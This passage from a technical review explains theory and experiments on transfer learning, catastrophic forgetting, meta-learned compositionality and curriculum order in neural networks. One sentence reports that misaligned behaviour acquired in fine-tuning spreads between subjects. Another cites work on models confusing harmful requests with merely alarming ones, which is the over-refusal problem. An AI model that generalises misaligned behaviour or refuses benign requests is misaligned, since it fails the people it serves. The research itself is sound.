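The model never trains on the pair 3 and 7. With the ranks in the top row, it correctly infers that 3 beats 7, but with those in the bottom row it wrongly infers that 7 beats 3. The more salient the conjunctions are, the smaller the weights needed for the corrections, and the closer the ranks move to those in the bottom row. A stronger penalty on large weights can cause the same error, even though such penalties usually help models generalise. If the training data contain no exception to the ranking, a kernel model makes no such mistakes unless its representation is fully conjunctive.

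Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned four Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 models, with one to four billion parameters, on comparisons between real or invented sports teams and between poker hands. Without the exception, the models correctly inferred the comparisons they hadn't been trained on. With it, they still mostly did well on comparisons on one side of the loop, such as 1 against 3, but their answers across the loop varied widely, and some models were wrong more than half the time. Adding items outside the loop hurt performance more than lengthening the loop did, as the theory predicts.

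The models that matched the theory most closely were those in which only the output layer was trained, with a penalty on changing its weights. As the penalty grew, the answer for 3 against 7 became systematically wrong, while 1 against 3 never fell below chance. But training only the output layer leaves the representation fixed, so these models are kernel models by construction. The experiment does show that a language model's representation is regular enough for the theory to apply, even though it was learned from ordinary text. Fully fine-tuned models match the theory less closely, and Cheng and Lippl leave a theory of feature learning on this task to future work.

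### Training a network to combine

All these learners store a value for each part in their weights. Another approach trains a network on so many small languages that it learns how to combine parts it has only just been given. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) calls this meta-learning for compositionality and presents it as an answer to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks don't explain why anyone who understands "John saw Mary" should also understand "Mary saw John".

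Each training episode uses new rules for translating made-up words into rows of coloured circles. The network, a transformer, receives several worked examples and a new instruction as a single input, and has to produce the corresponding circles. If the examples show that *dax* means a red circle, *dax blicket* means three red circles and *kiki* means a blue circle, then *kiki blicket* must mean three blue circles. Because word meanings change between episodes, the network can't rely on meanings stored in its weights and has to infer them from the examples. Its weights stay frozen during the test.

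On ten such instructions, 25 people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. Lake and Baroni's best training run produced a network that got all ten right when they took its most likely answer. With a variant of the method, they also brought the error below 1% on parts of two standard tests that put new words or new pairings of words into familiar sentence patterns. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar result for another network, which after meta-learning could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples.

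This training probably avoids the additive limit because it teaches an operation, such as "repeat the previous word's meaning three times", that applies to whatever word the input supplies. But the network still gets some new instructions wrong. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reported examples, and Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the network more thoroughly in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They kept Lake and Baroni's study examples and generated 100 new instructions, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the instructions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

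Accuracy depended on details that should be irrelevant. On one instruction, it was 62% when the word that the network had to use in a new way meant green, and 16% when it meant yellow. Changing the order of the study examples raised accuracy for yellow to 41%.

The rules in training had always produced between two and eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network could not learn a rule that repeats a colour nine times or only once. For such rules, it even failed to copy an answer that was among its study examples. They then trained new networks without any rules of length four, and these could not reliably apply one, although they had practised shorter and longer rules. Lake and Baroni report that their best network could infer some rules absent from its training, so it had not just memorised a list of them. But its success depended on how closely a new rule resembled the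 practised ones.

Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people would have no trouble with the missing length, but have not tested this. They also object that good behaviour would not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who asked for an explanation of why understanding one sentence comes with understanding the other. There is a proof of which new combinations the fixed-kernel models can and cannot get right, but no comparable result yet for meta-learned networks.

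## When an earlier task's representation helps or hurts a new task

Lake and Baroni's network could handle new words because its earlier training had prepared it for that kind of problem. Transfer is the effect of learning one task (the source task) on a later one (the target task). It is positive if the network does better on the target task than a network trained on that task alone, and negative if it does worse. The same representation can have either effect, depending on the target task and how much data the network gets for it.

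### Stretched directions

A deep linear network that starts with small weights represents its inputs mainly along the directions its task uses, because only those modes grow. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, give an exact formula for an infinitely wide linear network with one hidden layer and unlimited source data. Suppose the correct source answer depends only on an input's position along a direction b, a vector of length 1. After training, the dot product between the representations of x and x′ is

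x · x′ + χ (b · x)(b · x′), where χ = √(1 + γ²) − 1

The strength of feature learning, γ, is close to 0 in the lazy regime. If γ is 8.9, χ is about 8, which means training has stretched the representation threefold along b and left all other directions unchanged.

Suppose a network's inputs have two independent coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Training on the source task, which was to output x₁, has stretched the network's features to (3x₁, x₂). These features now stay fixed while a new output layer, starting from zero, learns from one example of the target task, the input (1, 1) with the answer 1. Gradient descent changes the output weights in proportion to the example's features, (3, 1), until the output is 1. The weights end at 0.3 and 0.1, so the network computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂. With unstretched features, it would compute 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

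The answer 1 is correct whether the target task is to output x₁ or to output x₂. The mean squared error on new inputs is very different in the two cases:

| Target task | Unstretched features | Stretched features |
|---|---|---|
| Output x₁ | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Output x₂ | 0.50 | 1.62 |

A network that always answered 0 would have an error of 1, so for the second task the stretched features are worse than no learning.

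A second example, (1, −1), removes the ambiguity, because its answer is 1 for the first task and −1 for the second. With both examples, either set of features eventually gives the right function. But the stretched representations of the two inputs, (3, 1) and (3, −1), have a cosine of 0.8, so the output layer learns the second task's opposite answers much more slowly than the first task's equal ones. If the source training had instead shrunk x₂ to zero, the output layer could not learn the second task from any number of examples.

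### Alignment between features and answers

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, calculated how much one task gains from another when a deep linear network learns both at once from noisy answers. The two tasks share the inputs and the hidden layer but have separate outputs. If each task consists of a single mode, the gain depends on the strengths of the two modes and the overlap of their input directions, but not on their output patterns. Two tasks that require opposite responses to the same feature therefore help each other as much as two that require the same response.

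In a network with 100 inputs and 50 outputs, noise completely hides a mode with a strength of 0.84 or less. Adding a second task with a strength of 3 and the same input direction creates a shared mode with a strength of √(0.84² + 3²) = 3.12, well above the threshold of 1 for the combined outputs. The network can then learn the first task, which it could not have learned without the second. If the first task already has a strength of 3, adding a well-aligned task helps it, but adding a poorly aligned one hurts it. At a strength of 100, other tasks have little effect, and that effect is harmful unless they are very closely aligned with the first.

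This analysis covers tasks learned together. In *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, Imani, Hu and White (2021) ran experiments on tasks learned one after the other. They applied singular value decomposition to a matrix with one row of features per example, which gives patterns uᵢ over the examples, each with a singular value σᵢ. For a list of answers y, they defined alignment as the sum of (uᵢ · y)² over all patterns with σᵢ above a chosen threshold. In the two-coordinate case with both examples, the singular value is 4.24 for the pattern of equal answers and 1.41 for the pattern of opposite answers. Without the normalisation that Imani and colleagues apply to the features, a threshold of 2 gives an alignment of 2 if the target is x₁ and 0 if it is x₂.

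Imani and colleagues first used artificial tasks with six variables, A to F. Each task had the form "if X is above 0.5, output Y, otherwise output Z". After a network learned a source task with three of the variables, its hidden layer was better aligned with a task that used the same three variables in different roles, and worse aligned with a task that used the other three. They then trained a linear model on 100 examples of each target task. For the related task, the features from the source network gave better results than the raw inputs or an untrained hidden layer, and for the unrelated task they gave worse results than both.

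The pattern also appeared in image networks. Imani and colleagues trained ResNets on either the natural or the artificial classes of ImageNet, then fine-tuned them on part of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10's natural classes, the network pretrained on natural classes reached 94.6% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the one pretrained on artificial classes. On the artificial classes, the order reversed, with 95.7% for the network pretrained on natural classes and 97.1% for the other. A difference in overall quality between the source datasets therefore cannot alone explain the results. Alignment, measured before fine-tuning, was also higher on average when the source and target classes were of the same type.

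Imani and colleagues produced strong negative transfer by training networks on images with random labels. A ResNet pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.0% accuracy on a 31-class target task. Training it on randomly labelled images from another collection before fine-tuning reduced this to 4.7%, barely better than guessing. Alignment fell for all six pairs of source and target collections. However, changing the source task affected both alignment and accuracy, so the experiment does not show that lower alignment caused the drop in accuracy. Earlier work had attributed negative transfer to ReLU units that stop responding, and these could also have contributed.

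### How much target data makes a fresh start better

Pre-training on a related source task helps only if the network would have done worse without it. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) therefore compares two networks trained on the same target data, one from scratch and one already trained on the source task. It defines transfer as the error of the first network minus the error of the second.

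Their main model is a deep linear network whose inputs have d random coordinates. The correct source answer is b · x and the correct target answer is t · x, where b and t are vectors of length 1 at an angle θ. The overlap of the tasks is cos θ. The network starts from tiny weights and learns the source task from unlimited data, and its hidden layer collapses until it represents only b · x. It then trains on n target examples, or ν = n/d examples per coordinate. If the target answers contain no noise, n is large and ν is below 1, the expected errors are:

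- 1 − ν for training from scratch
- 1 − cos²θ for frozen features, where only the output weights change
- (1 − ν)(2 − 2 cos θ) for fine-tuning, where all weights change

The n examples determine the target function along n of the d directions. A network trained from scratch treats the function as zero along the others, while a fine-tuned network keeps the source function there. With frozen features, the network can only rescale b · x, so it never learns the part of the target that lies outside b. The formulas give these errors:

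| Method | Overlap | ν = 0.2 | ν = 0.5 | ν = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | any | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Frozen features | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Frozen features | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Frozen features | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.3 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

Tahir and colleagues present such results as a phase diagram, which maps where transfer is positive or negative. Frozen features beat training from scratch only while ν, the number of target examples per coordinate, is below cos²θ, the square of the overlap. At an overlap of 0.6, that limit is 0.36. While ν is below 1, fine-tuning helps if the overlap is above ½ (an angle below 60°) and hurts if it is smaller, regardless of the amount of data. Once ν exceeds 1, the data determine the whole function and fine-tuning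 gives the same result as training from scratch.

When the target answers are noisy and ν is close to 1, a network trained from scratch overfits the noise so badly that frozen features can do better even with an overlap of zero. This apparent benefit disappeared in simulations when Tahir and colleagues gave the network trained from scratch a suitable amount of weight decay, so a poorly tuned comparison can make transfer look useful when it is not. A similar penalty on the frozen network's output weights raises the error, so it does not cure negative transfer.

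Tahir and colleagues also tested frozen features in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A teacher network with 100 hidden units defined the target task, and the same teacher with some units removed defined the source task. The error with frozen features should level off at the size of the part of the target that those features cannot express. They predicted that transfer would become negative where the error of a network trained from scratch fell below this level, and the prediction became more accurate as the target dataset grew. They had to estimate the error of training from scratch by fitting measurements, because they knew of no theory that predicts it.

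### Similar data and similar features

In Tahir and colleagues' model, the source and target tasks have the same distribution of inputs, so comparing inputs cannot show which tasks will transfer. One can also compare the answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In this model, it equals the mean squared difference between the source and target functions, divided by twice the variance of the noise.

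With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the divergence is 4 / 0.08 = 50 if the target function is the opposite of the source function, −b · x, but only 2 / 0.08 = 25 if the target direction is perpendicular to b. Yet frozen features can express the opposite function perfectly, by reversing the sign of the output weights, and cannot express any part of the perpendicular one. Tahir and colleagues prove that for any function a set of features can express, the same features can express another at an arbitrarily large divergence from it.

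The proof shows that transfer can be good even when the distance between datasets is large, but such distances may still be informative in other cases. The proof also assumes that only the output weights are relearned. In the noise-free formula for fine-tuning, the error is 1 − ν times the mean squared difference between the two functions, so it rises with the divergence. The opposite task is ideal for frozen features but is the worst case for fine-tuning, with an error of 4(1 − ν). The kind of similarity that predicts transfer therefore depends on which weights can change.

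### Strong feature learning and noisy source data

Frozen features fail so badly in that model because the hidden layer has lost every direction except b. Lauditi and colleagues' formula for stretched features describes a milder case, in which the other directions survive. With unlimited source data and noise-free target answers, the expected error for a newly trained output layer is

(1 − ν) [1 − cos²θ (1 − 1/(1 + χν)²)]

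This is never higher than 1 − ν, the value when training from scratch. With an overlap of 0.6, ν = 0.5 and χ = 8, it is 0.33, compared with 0.50 from scratch and 0.64 with collapsed features. In the two-coordinate example, stretching hurt because the only training example happened to have the same answer for both tasks. With very many coordinates and examples, such coincidences average out.

With limited source data, the network also stretches its representation along a direction that reflects chance patterns in its source examples. If feature learning is extremely strong, the representation collapses onto a single mixture of the useful direction and this chance direction. Let ν_s be the number of source examples per coordinate, capped at 1. If the chance direction is unrelated to the target, the error with frozen features is 1 − ν_s cos²θ. Training from scratch is then better when ν, the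 number of target examples per coordinate, exceeds ν_s cos²θ. For identical tasks, this means having more target examples than source examples. With an overlap of 0.6 and ν_s = 0.5, the threshold is 0.18 target examples per coordinate.

Between these extremes, Lauditi and colleagues show that mixing the useful and accidental directions can cause negative transfer. They do not calculate the size of the mixing terms, so their theory does not fully specify when this happens. In their experiments with CIFAR-10 images, stronger feature learning on the source task gave lower errors when there were few target examples, and the advantage shrank as the target dataset grew.

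An intermediate strength of feature learning may be safest. Tahir and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a source task that lacked 90% of the target teacher's hidden units. Networks with unrestricted feature learning transferred poorly at nearly every target dataset size. A penalty that kept the weights closer to their starting values removed the negative transfer, but Tahir and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best results on the target task, which is hard to do in advance.

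Overlapping input directions also do not guarantee that an earlier task will help with a new one in a nonlinear network. Lauditi and colleagues found that learning a linear function helped a ReLU network learn the square of that function. But learning a fifth-degree polynomial did not help with a second-degree one, even though the directions they depended on had an overlap of 0.8. They attribute the lack of benefit to features of the more complicated function that the simpler one does not need.

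### Transfer in large pre-trained models

The evidence from large language models is less direct. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) compared 757 fine-tuned models, built from ten base models and ten training datasets. The base model influenced the final representation more than the fine-tuning data, which fits the idea that a network's existing features strongly constrain what it learns next. The fine-tuning data were all in English, but gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, correlated strongly with gains on its Japanese and Chinese versions. English and Japanese share few words, so similarity between the texts would be a poor guide to this transfer.

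*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning often teaches a model the format of the test. This could explain the results in all three languages even if the models do not represent the same knowledge in a similar way in each. If the explanation is right, the models that gain from fine-tuning should be the same ones that gain from reasoning step by step before they answer, and the paper's experiments support this prediction. The models may then be carrying over the skill of answering such questions from one language to another, which a researcher who defined task similarity by language or subject would miss. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that misaligned behaviour spread more readily between subjects than between kinds of task. None of these results tests the theory's prediction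 about alignment between features and target answers.

For fixed features, the theory and the smaller experiments favour that alignment as the predictor of transfer. For fine-tuning with little data, transfer also depends on how close the source function is to the target function. Both are hard to measure beforehand. The features depend on the source data, the starting weights and the strength of feature learning, so they are unknown until source training is finished. Measuring alignment also requires answers for the target task, which are scarce when transfer is most valuable. In the two-coordinate example, the input (1, 1) has the answer 1 for both target tasks, so it is impossible to tell from that input and answer alone whether the stretched features would reduce the error to 0.02 or raise it to 1.62.

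## How task similarity governs forgetting

When a network learns a new task, it changes weights that its old answers also depend on. This caused McCloskey and Cohen's network to forget sums that included a one when they trained it on sums that included a two. In the simplest model, forgetting is worst when the tasks are partly similar, and zero when they are identical or unrelated.

### Two inputs at an angle

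Suppose a linear model f(x) = w · x starts with all its weights at zero. It learns the correct answer for an input x₁, then trains only on a second input x₂. Both inputs have length 1, and the angle between them is θ. Assume one weight vector w* gives the correct answer for both. In the plane of the two inputs, w* has a component of size a along x₁ and one of size b perpendicular to x₁.

Training on x₁ sets the weights to a times x₁. It reveals nothing about b, because x₁ does not extend in that direction. The forgetting then follows in three steps:

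- The model's answer for x₂ is a cos θ, but the correct answer is a cos θ + b sin θ, so the error is b sin θ.
- Gradient descent on x₂ can move the weights only along x₂. To remove the error, it adds b sin θ times x₂.
- This changes the answer for x₁ by b sin θ times the dot product of the two inputs, which is cos θ.

The squared error that returns on the first input is therefore b² cos²θ sin²θ.

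The sine measures how much the model still has to learn from x₂, and the cosine measures how much of the correction spreads to x₁. There is nothing left to correct when the inputs are identical, and the correction doesn't affect x₁ when they are perpendicular. Their product is largest at 45°. If a and b are both 1, the correct answers at that angle are 1 for x₁ and 1.41 for x₂. After learning x₁, the model answers 0.71 for x₂, and correcting this to 1.41 raises its answer for x₁ from 1 to 1.5.

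The peak at 45° depends on b staying constant as the angle changes. If the correct answers are fixed at 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, b has to grow as the inputs get closer. The squared error on x₁ is then cos²θ (1 + cos θ)², which rises steadily from 0 for perpendicular inputs to 4 for identical ones. So when similar inputs need opposite answers, as the sparrow and the penguin do, forgetting increases with similarity.

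In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analysed tasks with many examples each. Each task's inputs span several directions, so two tasks have several angles between them, called principal angles. If one set of weights can solve both tasks, the model avoids forgetting for all possible answers only if every principal angle is 0° or 90°.

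Evron and colleagues also let the model alternate between two tasks. In the two-input example, the squared error on x₁ after n rounds is b² (cos²θ)^(2n−1) sin²θ. With b = 1, this gives:

| Angle | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 30° | 0.188 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 45° | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.000 |
| 60° | 0.188 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

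Repetition reduces forgetting at every angle between 0° and 90°, but slowly when the inputs are very similar, because each correction is small. As repetitions increase, the angle that causes the most forgetting therefore moves towards 0°. Evron and colleagues use this result to qualify an earlier claim that more similar tasks are always riskier. They attribute that claim to a loose upper bound.

The similarity of the first and last tasks is not enough to predict forgetting if the model learns other tasks in between. Suppose it learns x₁ and then 90 more inputs, each turned 1° further, so that the last is perpendicular to x₁. Each step changes the weights only slightly, but the squared error on x₁ ends at 0.97b². Training on the last input directly after x₁ would have caused no forgetting. Evron and colleagues prove that with enough tasks, each seen once, a model can forget almost everything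 it learned from the earlier ones.

### Forgetting in image networks

The peak first attracted attention in experiments on image networks. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained networks on pairs of tasks made from CIFAR-10 and got seemingly conflicting results, with similarity reducing forgetting in one experiment and increasing it in another. In the first, a network that had learned to tell two objects apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task was about objects than when it was about animals. In the other, the first task had four classes, two animals and two objects, and a second task about objects made the network forget the object classes more than the animal classes.

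Their explanation is that the network's representation determines which tasks are dissimilar. Training only on ships and trucks doesn't require a network to represent animals differently from objects, so even a task about animals overlaps with what it has learned. The four-class task does require the network to separate animals from objects, so it forgets less about the animal classes when it then trains on objects.

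Ramasesh and colleagues expressed this in a model whose features are frozen during the second task. The one-step formula then applies, with the dot product of the features as the kernel. If the features for the two tasks are orthogonal, training on the second task causes no forgetting, however much the output weights change.

Ramasesh and colleagues tested the role of representations by adding a third class, "other", to the first task, made up of images from the CIFAR-10 classes that neither task used. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently from familiar ones, and networks trained with the class could forget less. In a smaller network with frozen features, they rotated the second task's features away from the first task's, which also reduced forgetting. The rotation is good causal evidence because it changes how similar the representations are without changing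 the images or labels.

To vary similarity gradually, they blended each image and label from the old task with an image and label from a new one. A mixing parameter λ set the new task's share, so that λ = 0 repeated the old task and λ = 1 was entirely new. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate values. This experiment isolates similarity less well than the rotation experiment, because lowering λ makes the second task more similar but also puts more of the old training material into it. The first task again included an "other" class, so the result applies to networks that had learned to treat the new images as different.

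Much of what these networks "forgot" was still present in their hidden activity. Ramasesh and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes, trained three kinds of image network on one and then the other, and fitted a new linear classifier for the first task to the resulting hidden activity:

| Network | Accuracy before the second task | Accuracy after it | With a new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
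| DenseNet | 87% | 48% | 80% |
| ResNet | 77% | 59% | 76% |
| VGG | 80% | 59% | 79% |

The same kind of classifier reached only 42 to 54% on the activity of untrained networks. Most of the damage was in the layers nearest the output. Resetting those layers to their earlier weights restored much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the layers nearest the input helped far less.

### Re-used units and idle units

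A teacher-student model allows more exact control of similarity than blended photographs. In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained a student with two hidden units on two teachers in turn, each with one hidden unit. The student used separate output weights for each task, so it had enough capacity to learn both perfectly. They measured task similarity as the cosine between the two teachers' input weights.

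Forgetting again peaked at intermediate similarity. With orthogonal teachers, performance on the first task stayed stable for a while after the switch, then declined somewhat. With identical teachers, it worsened quickly at first, then largely recovered. Relearning the same task can temporarily hurt performance because the new output weights start untrained, and their errors also change the shared hidden layer.

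Lee and colleagues distinguish the similarity of two tasks' features, which the weights into the hidden layer compute, from the similarity of their readouts, which are the weights from the hidden layer to the output. Deciding whether a digit is odd and deciding whether it is greater than 4 can use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but can use the same readout.

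They varied both in simulations of much wider networks. High readout similarity made forgetting start faster. Ramasesh and colleagues' formula for networks with separate output layers suggests a reason, since it multiplies the change in the old answers by the dot product of the two tasks' output weights. The best and worst cases depended on when forgetting was measured:

| Measure | Least forgetting | Most forgetting |
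|---|---|---|
| Highest level reached | Unrelated features, identical readouts | Very similar but not identical tasks |
| Level at the end of training | Identical features and readouts | Moderately similar tasks |

When one kind of similarity varied and the other stayed fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of similarity. Two nearly identical tasks can thus cause a large error that further training mostly repairs, so the level of similarity that appears to cause the most forgetting may depend on how long a study continues training.

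Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, examined individual hidden units to find the cause of the peak in forgetting. After the first task, one of the student's two units matches the first teacher and the other is almost idle. If the second teacher is identical to the first, the student re-uses the trained unit, which moves briefly and returns. If the second teacher is orthogonal, the idle unit learns the new task and the trained one hardly moves. At intermediate similarity, the trained unit turns partway towards the second teacher, which worsens performance on the first task, and the idle unit learns the rest of the second task.

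The student's weights showed this pattern. The more similar the teachers were, the faster the trained unit moved just after the switch and the slower the idle one grew. Relying entirely on the trained unit also did less harm as similarity rose. Forgetting is therefore worst at intermediate similarity, where re-use is both common and harmful.

Lee and colleagues found related evidence in networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of pictures of clothing. They measured each hidden unit's importance by how much the error rose when they switched it off. Performance on the first task depended mostly on one or two units, and these tended to matter more for the second task when the tasks were more similar. This is only a correlation, but in the teacher-student model they also intervened on re-use with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to a weight according to its importance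 for the first task. With a strong enough penalty, the student forgot similarly little at every level of similarity except when the teachers were identical. The peak largely disappeared when the penalty discouraged re-use, which supports the explanation well.

Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, did not remove the peak. It worked better than the penalty when the teachers were nearly identical or nearly orthogonal, and worse at some similarities in between. At intermediate similarity, starting again from random weights and training on both tasks gave better results than continuing from the weights learned on the first task.

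### A plant task for people and networks

People also confuse new knowledge with old when the two are similar. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) compared people and deep linear networks on the same two tasks. In each task, the learner placed six plants on a ring, first at their summer location and then at their winter location. A fixed rule connected the two seasons, such as "winter is 120° clockwise from summer". After 120 trials, six new plants appeared, with no announcement that the task had changed. Their rule was the same (103 people), 30° different (the Near group, 101) or 180° different (the Far group, 101). After another 120 trials, the first plants returned, with feedback only on their summer locations.

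Holton and colleagues measured interference as the probability that a learner applied the second rule to the first plants. On those plants, networks in the Near condition used the second rule, while networks in the Far condition went back to the first. Starting the second task was easiest when the rule stayed the same and hardest in the Far condition. Networks in the Near condition therefore gained from re-using their knowledge, but they also lost the first rule.

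A rule change of 180° makes the tasks orthogonal for the network, not opposite. The correct output for a plant consists of four numbers, the coordinates of its summer and winter locations. If the first rule is 90° and a plant's summer location is (1, 0), its full target is (1, 0, 0, 1). A second-task plant with the same summer location has the target (1, 0, −0.5, 0.87) under a Near rule of 120° and (1, 0, 0, −1) under the Far rule. The cosine with the first target is 0.93 for the Near rule and 0 for the Far rule. Under the Far rule, the cosine is 0 for any pair of summer locations.

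The theory of modes explains much of what the networks did. In the Far condition, the targets require output patterns that the first task did not use, so new modes have to grow from almost nothing. The loss did plateau at first, as it had at the start of the first task, and the networks ended up representing the two tasks in separate sets of hidden directions. In the Near condition, the networks reused the existing directions and changed their output weights to fit the new rule. Each plant has its own input unit, so training on the new plants does not change the old plants' input weights. But the old plants share the altered output weights, so the networks' predictions of their winter locations change too.

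People showed the same pattern less sharply. Among those who had learned the second task, the Near group was more likely on average than the Far group to apply its rule to the first plants (95% confidence interval for the difference in probability: 0.08 to 0.31). Holton and colleagues excluded the 21 people in the Near group and 7 in the Far group who had not learned the second task. Those people could hardly have applied its rule to the first plants, so the uneven exclusions may have widened the gap. The experiment also included no rule changes between 30° and 180°, so its results cannot locate a peak.

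People differed widely. Those whom Holton and colleagues call "lumpers" applied one rule to all the plants. They learned the second task faster and were better at inferring a plant's winter location when they had never received winter feedback on it, but they suffered more interference. "Splitters" avoided interference and remembered the plants' individual properties better, but were worse at transferring and inferring the rule. Networks with small starting weights (the rich regime) behaved like lumpers, and networks with large ones (the lazy regime) behaved like splitters. This match shows that a difference in learning regime is enough to produce both profiles, but people may differ for another reason.

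### When separate modules help

If shared representations cause the interference, giving each task its own part of the network should prevent it. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the plant task with recurrent networks. It compared a single network with a modular one, which sent each task's plants to a separate group of hidden units and had one output layer shared by both groups. The single network had 50 hidden units and the modular one had two groups of 25, according to *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper on what appears to be the same study. The starting weights were scaled by factors from 0.001 to 2.

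The benefit of modules depended on the scale of the starting weights. With large starting weights, hidden activity varied in many independent directions, and the two designs behaved alike. When the starting weights were small, the activity varied in only a few directions, and the single network had much more interference than the modular one. In the modular network, the hidden directions for the two tasks stayed close together when the rules were the same, moved partly apart in the Near condition and separated most in the Far condition. This pattern was less clear in the single network.

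These results are weaker evidence about dimensionality than the second title suggests. The scale of the starting weights also changes how training proceeds, as Korte and colleagues acknowledge, so the number of directions may not be the cause. The experimenters also routed each plant to the right module, which gave the modular network information that the single network lacked. A system that has to work out which task it faces could send an input to the wrong module. The modular network was protected, but its transfer was low at every level of rule similarity.

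The single network also shows that where forgetting peaks depends on how it is measured. With small starting weights, the tendency to apply the second rule was strongest in the Near condition, but accuracy on the first task fell most in the Far condition, where the tasks were least similar. One likely reason is that the wrong rule gives an answer only 30° off in the Near condition, compared with 180° in the Far condition.

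### What carries over to language models

None of these experiments used a large language model, so they do not show whether forgetting in such models peaks at intermediate similarity. But the two-input derivation applies to any model whose kernel stays fixed, if we replace the inputs with the gradients for two examples. Wang and colleagues measured nearly constant kernels, which suggests that a fixed kernel may be a fair approximation for some fine-tuning. The relevant similarity would then be the angle between gradients, which may differ from the similarity of two texts in topic or wording.

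Even with a fixed kernel, forgetting may not peak at intermediate similarity. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, harmful requests and those that only sound alarming need opposite responses, as in the example with answers of 1 and −1, so the derivation predicts the most damage where the overlap is greatest. Separating the two kinds of request beforehand helped in these experiments, as the "other" class did in image networks. Lu and colleagues studied interference within one round of training rather than the loss of an earlier task, but both depend on a correction spreading through shared weights.

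Two new tasks that overlap equally with an old one can also cause very different amounts of forgetting. If a language model already gives nearly correct answers on one of them, fine-tuning on that task makes only small corrections, which have little effect on the old task.

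## What the order of training examples changes

The order of training can cause forgetting, but it can also help a network learn. A curriculum is an order of training examples or tasks, often from easy to hard, chosen to make learning faster or better.

Order matters because each correction depends on the error remaining after earlier examples. For example, suppose a linear model has one relevant and one irrelevant input, and the correct answer always equals the relevant input. The easy example is (1, 0) and the hard one is (1, 1), both with the answer 1. The weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.5. If the easy example comes first, it raises the relevant weight to 0.5 and leaves the irrelevant weight at 0. The model then answers 0.5 for the hard example, and the correction adds 0.25 to both weights. If the hard example comes first, it raises both weights to 0.5, and the easy one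 then adds 0.25 to the relevant weight.

The relevant weight ends at 0.75 in both cases, but the irrelevant weight ends at 0.25 with the easy example first and at 0.5 with the hard one first. For the new input (1, −1), whose correct output is 1, easy-first training gives 0.5 and hard-first training gives 0.25. But if training repeats both examples until no error remains, the weights end at (1, 0) in either order.

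In the rich regime, early examples also shape the representation that the network uses to compare later ones. But long training on stored data can remove the effects of order in this regime too.

### Learning which inputs to ignore

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, analysed a large version of this problem. A teacher labels each example with the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, but only a fraction ρ of the weights are nonzero (one half in most of the analysis). Inputs with zero weight are irrelevant, so the student has to learn which inputs to ignore as well as how to weigh the rest. The irrelevant inputs are all zero in easy examples and vary as much as the relevant ones in hard examples.

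The student's accuracy on new examples is

½ + (1/π) arcsin(R / √(T(Q_r + ΔQ_i)))

Q_r and Q_i are the squared sizes of the student's relevant and irrelevant weights, and T is the squared size of the teacher's weights. R is the dot product of the student's relevant weights with the teacher's, and Δ is the variance of the irrelevant inputs. A student whose relevant weights match the teacher's exactly classifies every easy example correctly. On hard examples with Δ = 1, its accuracy is 75% if Q_i equals Q_r, and 83% if Q_i is a third of Q_r.

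Saglietti and colleagues first considered online learning, in which the student trains on each example once. They derived equations for how learning proceeds on average with very many inputs, and used them to choose the best learning rate, weight decay and starting weights for each order. Easy-first training gave higher accuracy on hard examples than random order for every dataset size they examined. The gain was mainly in speed, as final accuracy improved only modestly.

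Hard-first training also beat random order in some cases, and with few examples it could be the best of the three orders. This may be because the noise in hard examples does so much damage that it is better to finish on clean ones. Hard-first training also did best when the student started with large weights. Saglietti and colleagues interpret a hard-first advantage as a sign of badly chosen settings, but this does not explain the cases with few examples, where they had optimised the settings.

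The advantage disappears when the student trains on each part of the data until it converges. The loss in this model is convex, and weight decay gives it a single minimum, so training on the last part of the data leads to the same weights wherever it starts. In the two-weight example, training on the easy example alone brings the weights to about (1, 0). Training on the hard example alone, with very weak weight decay, then moves them to (0.5, 0.5), which they would also have reached without the easy example.

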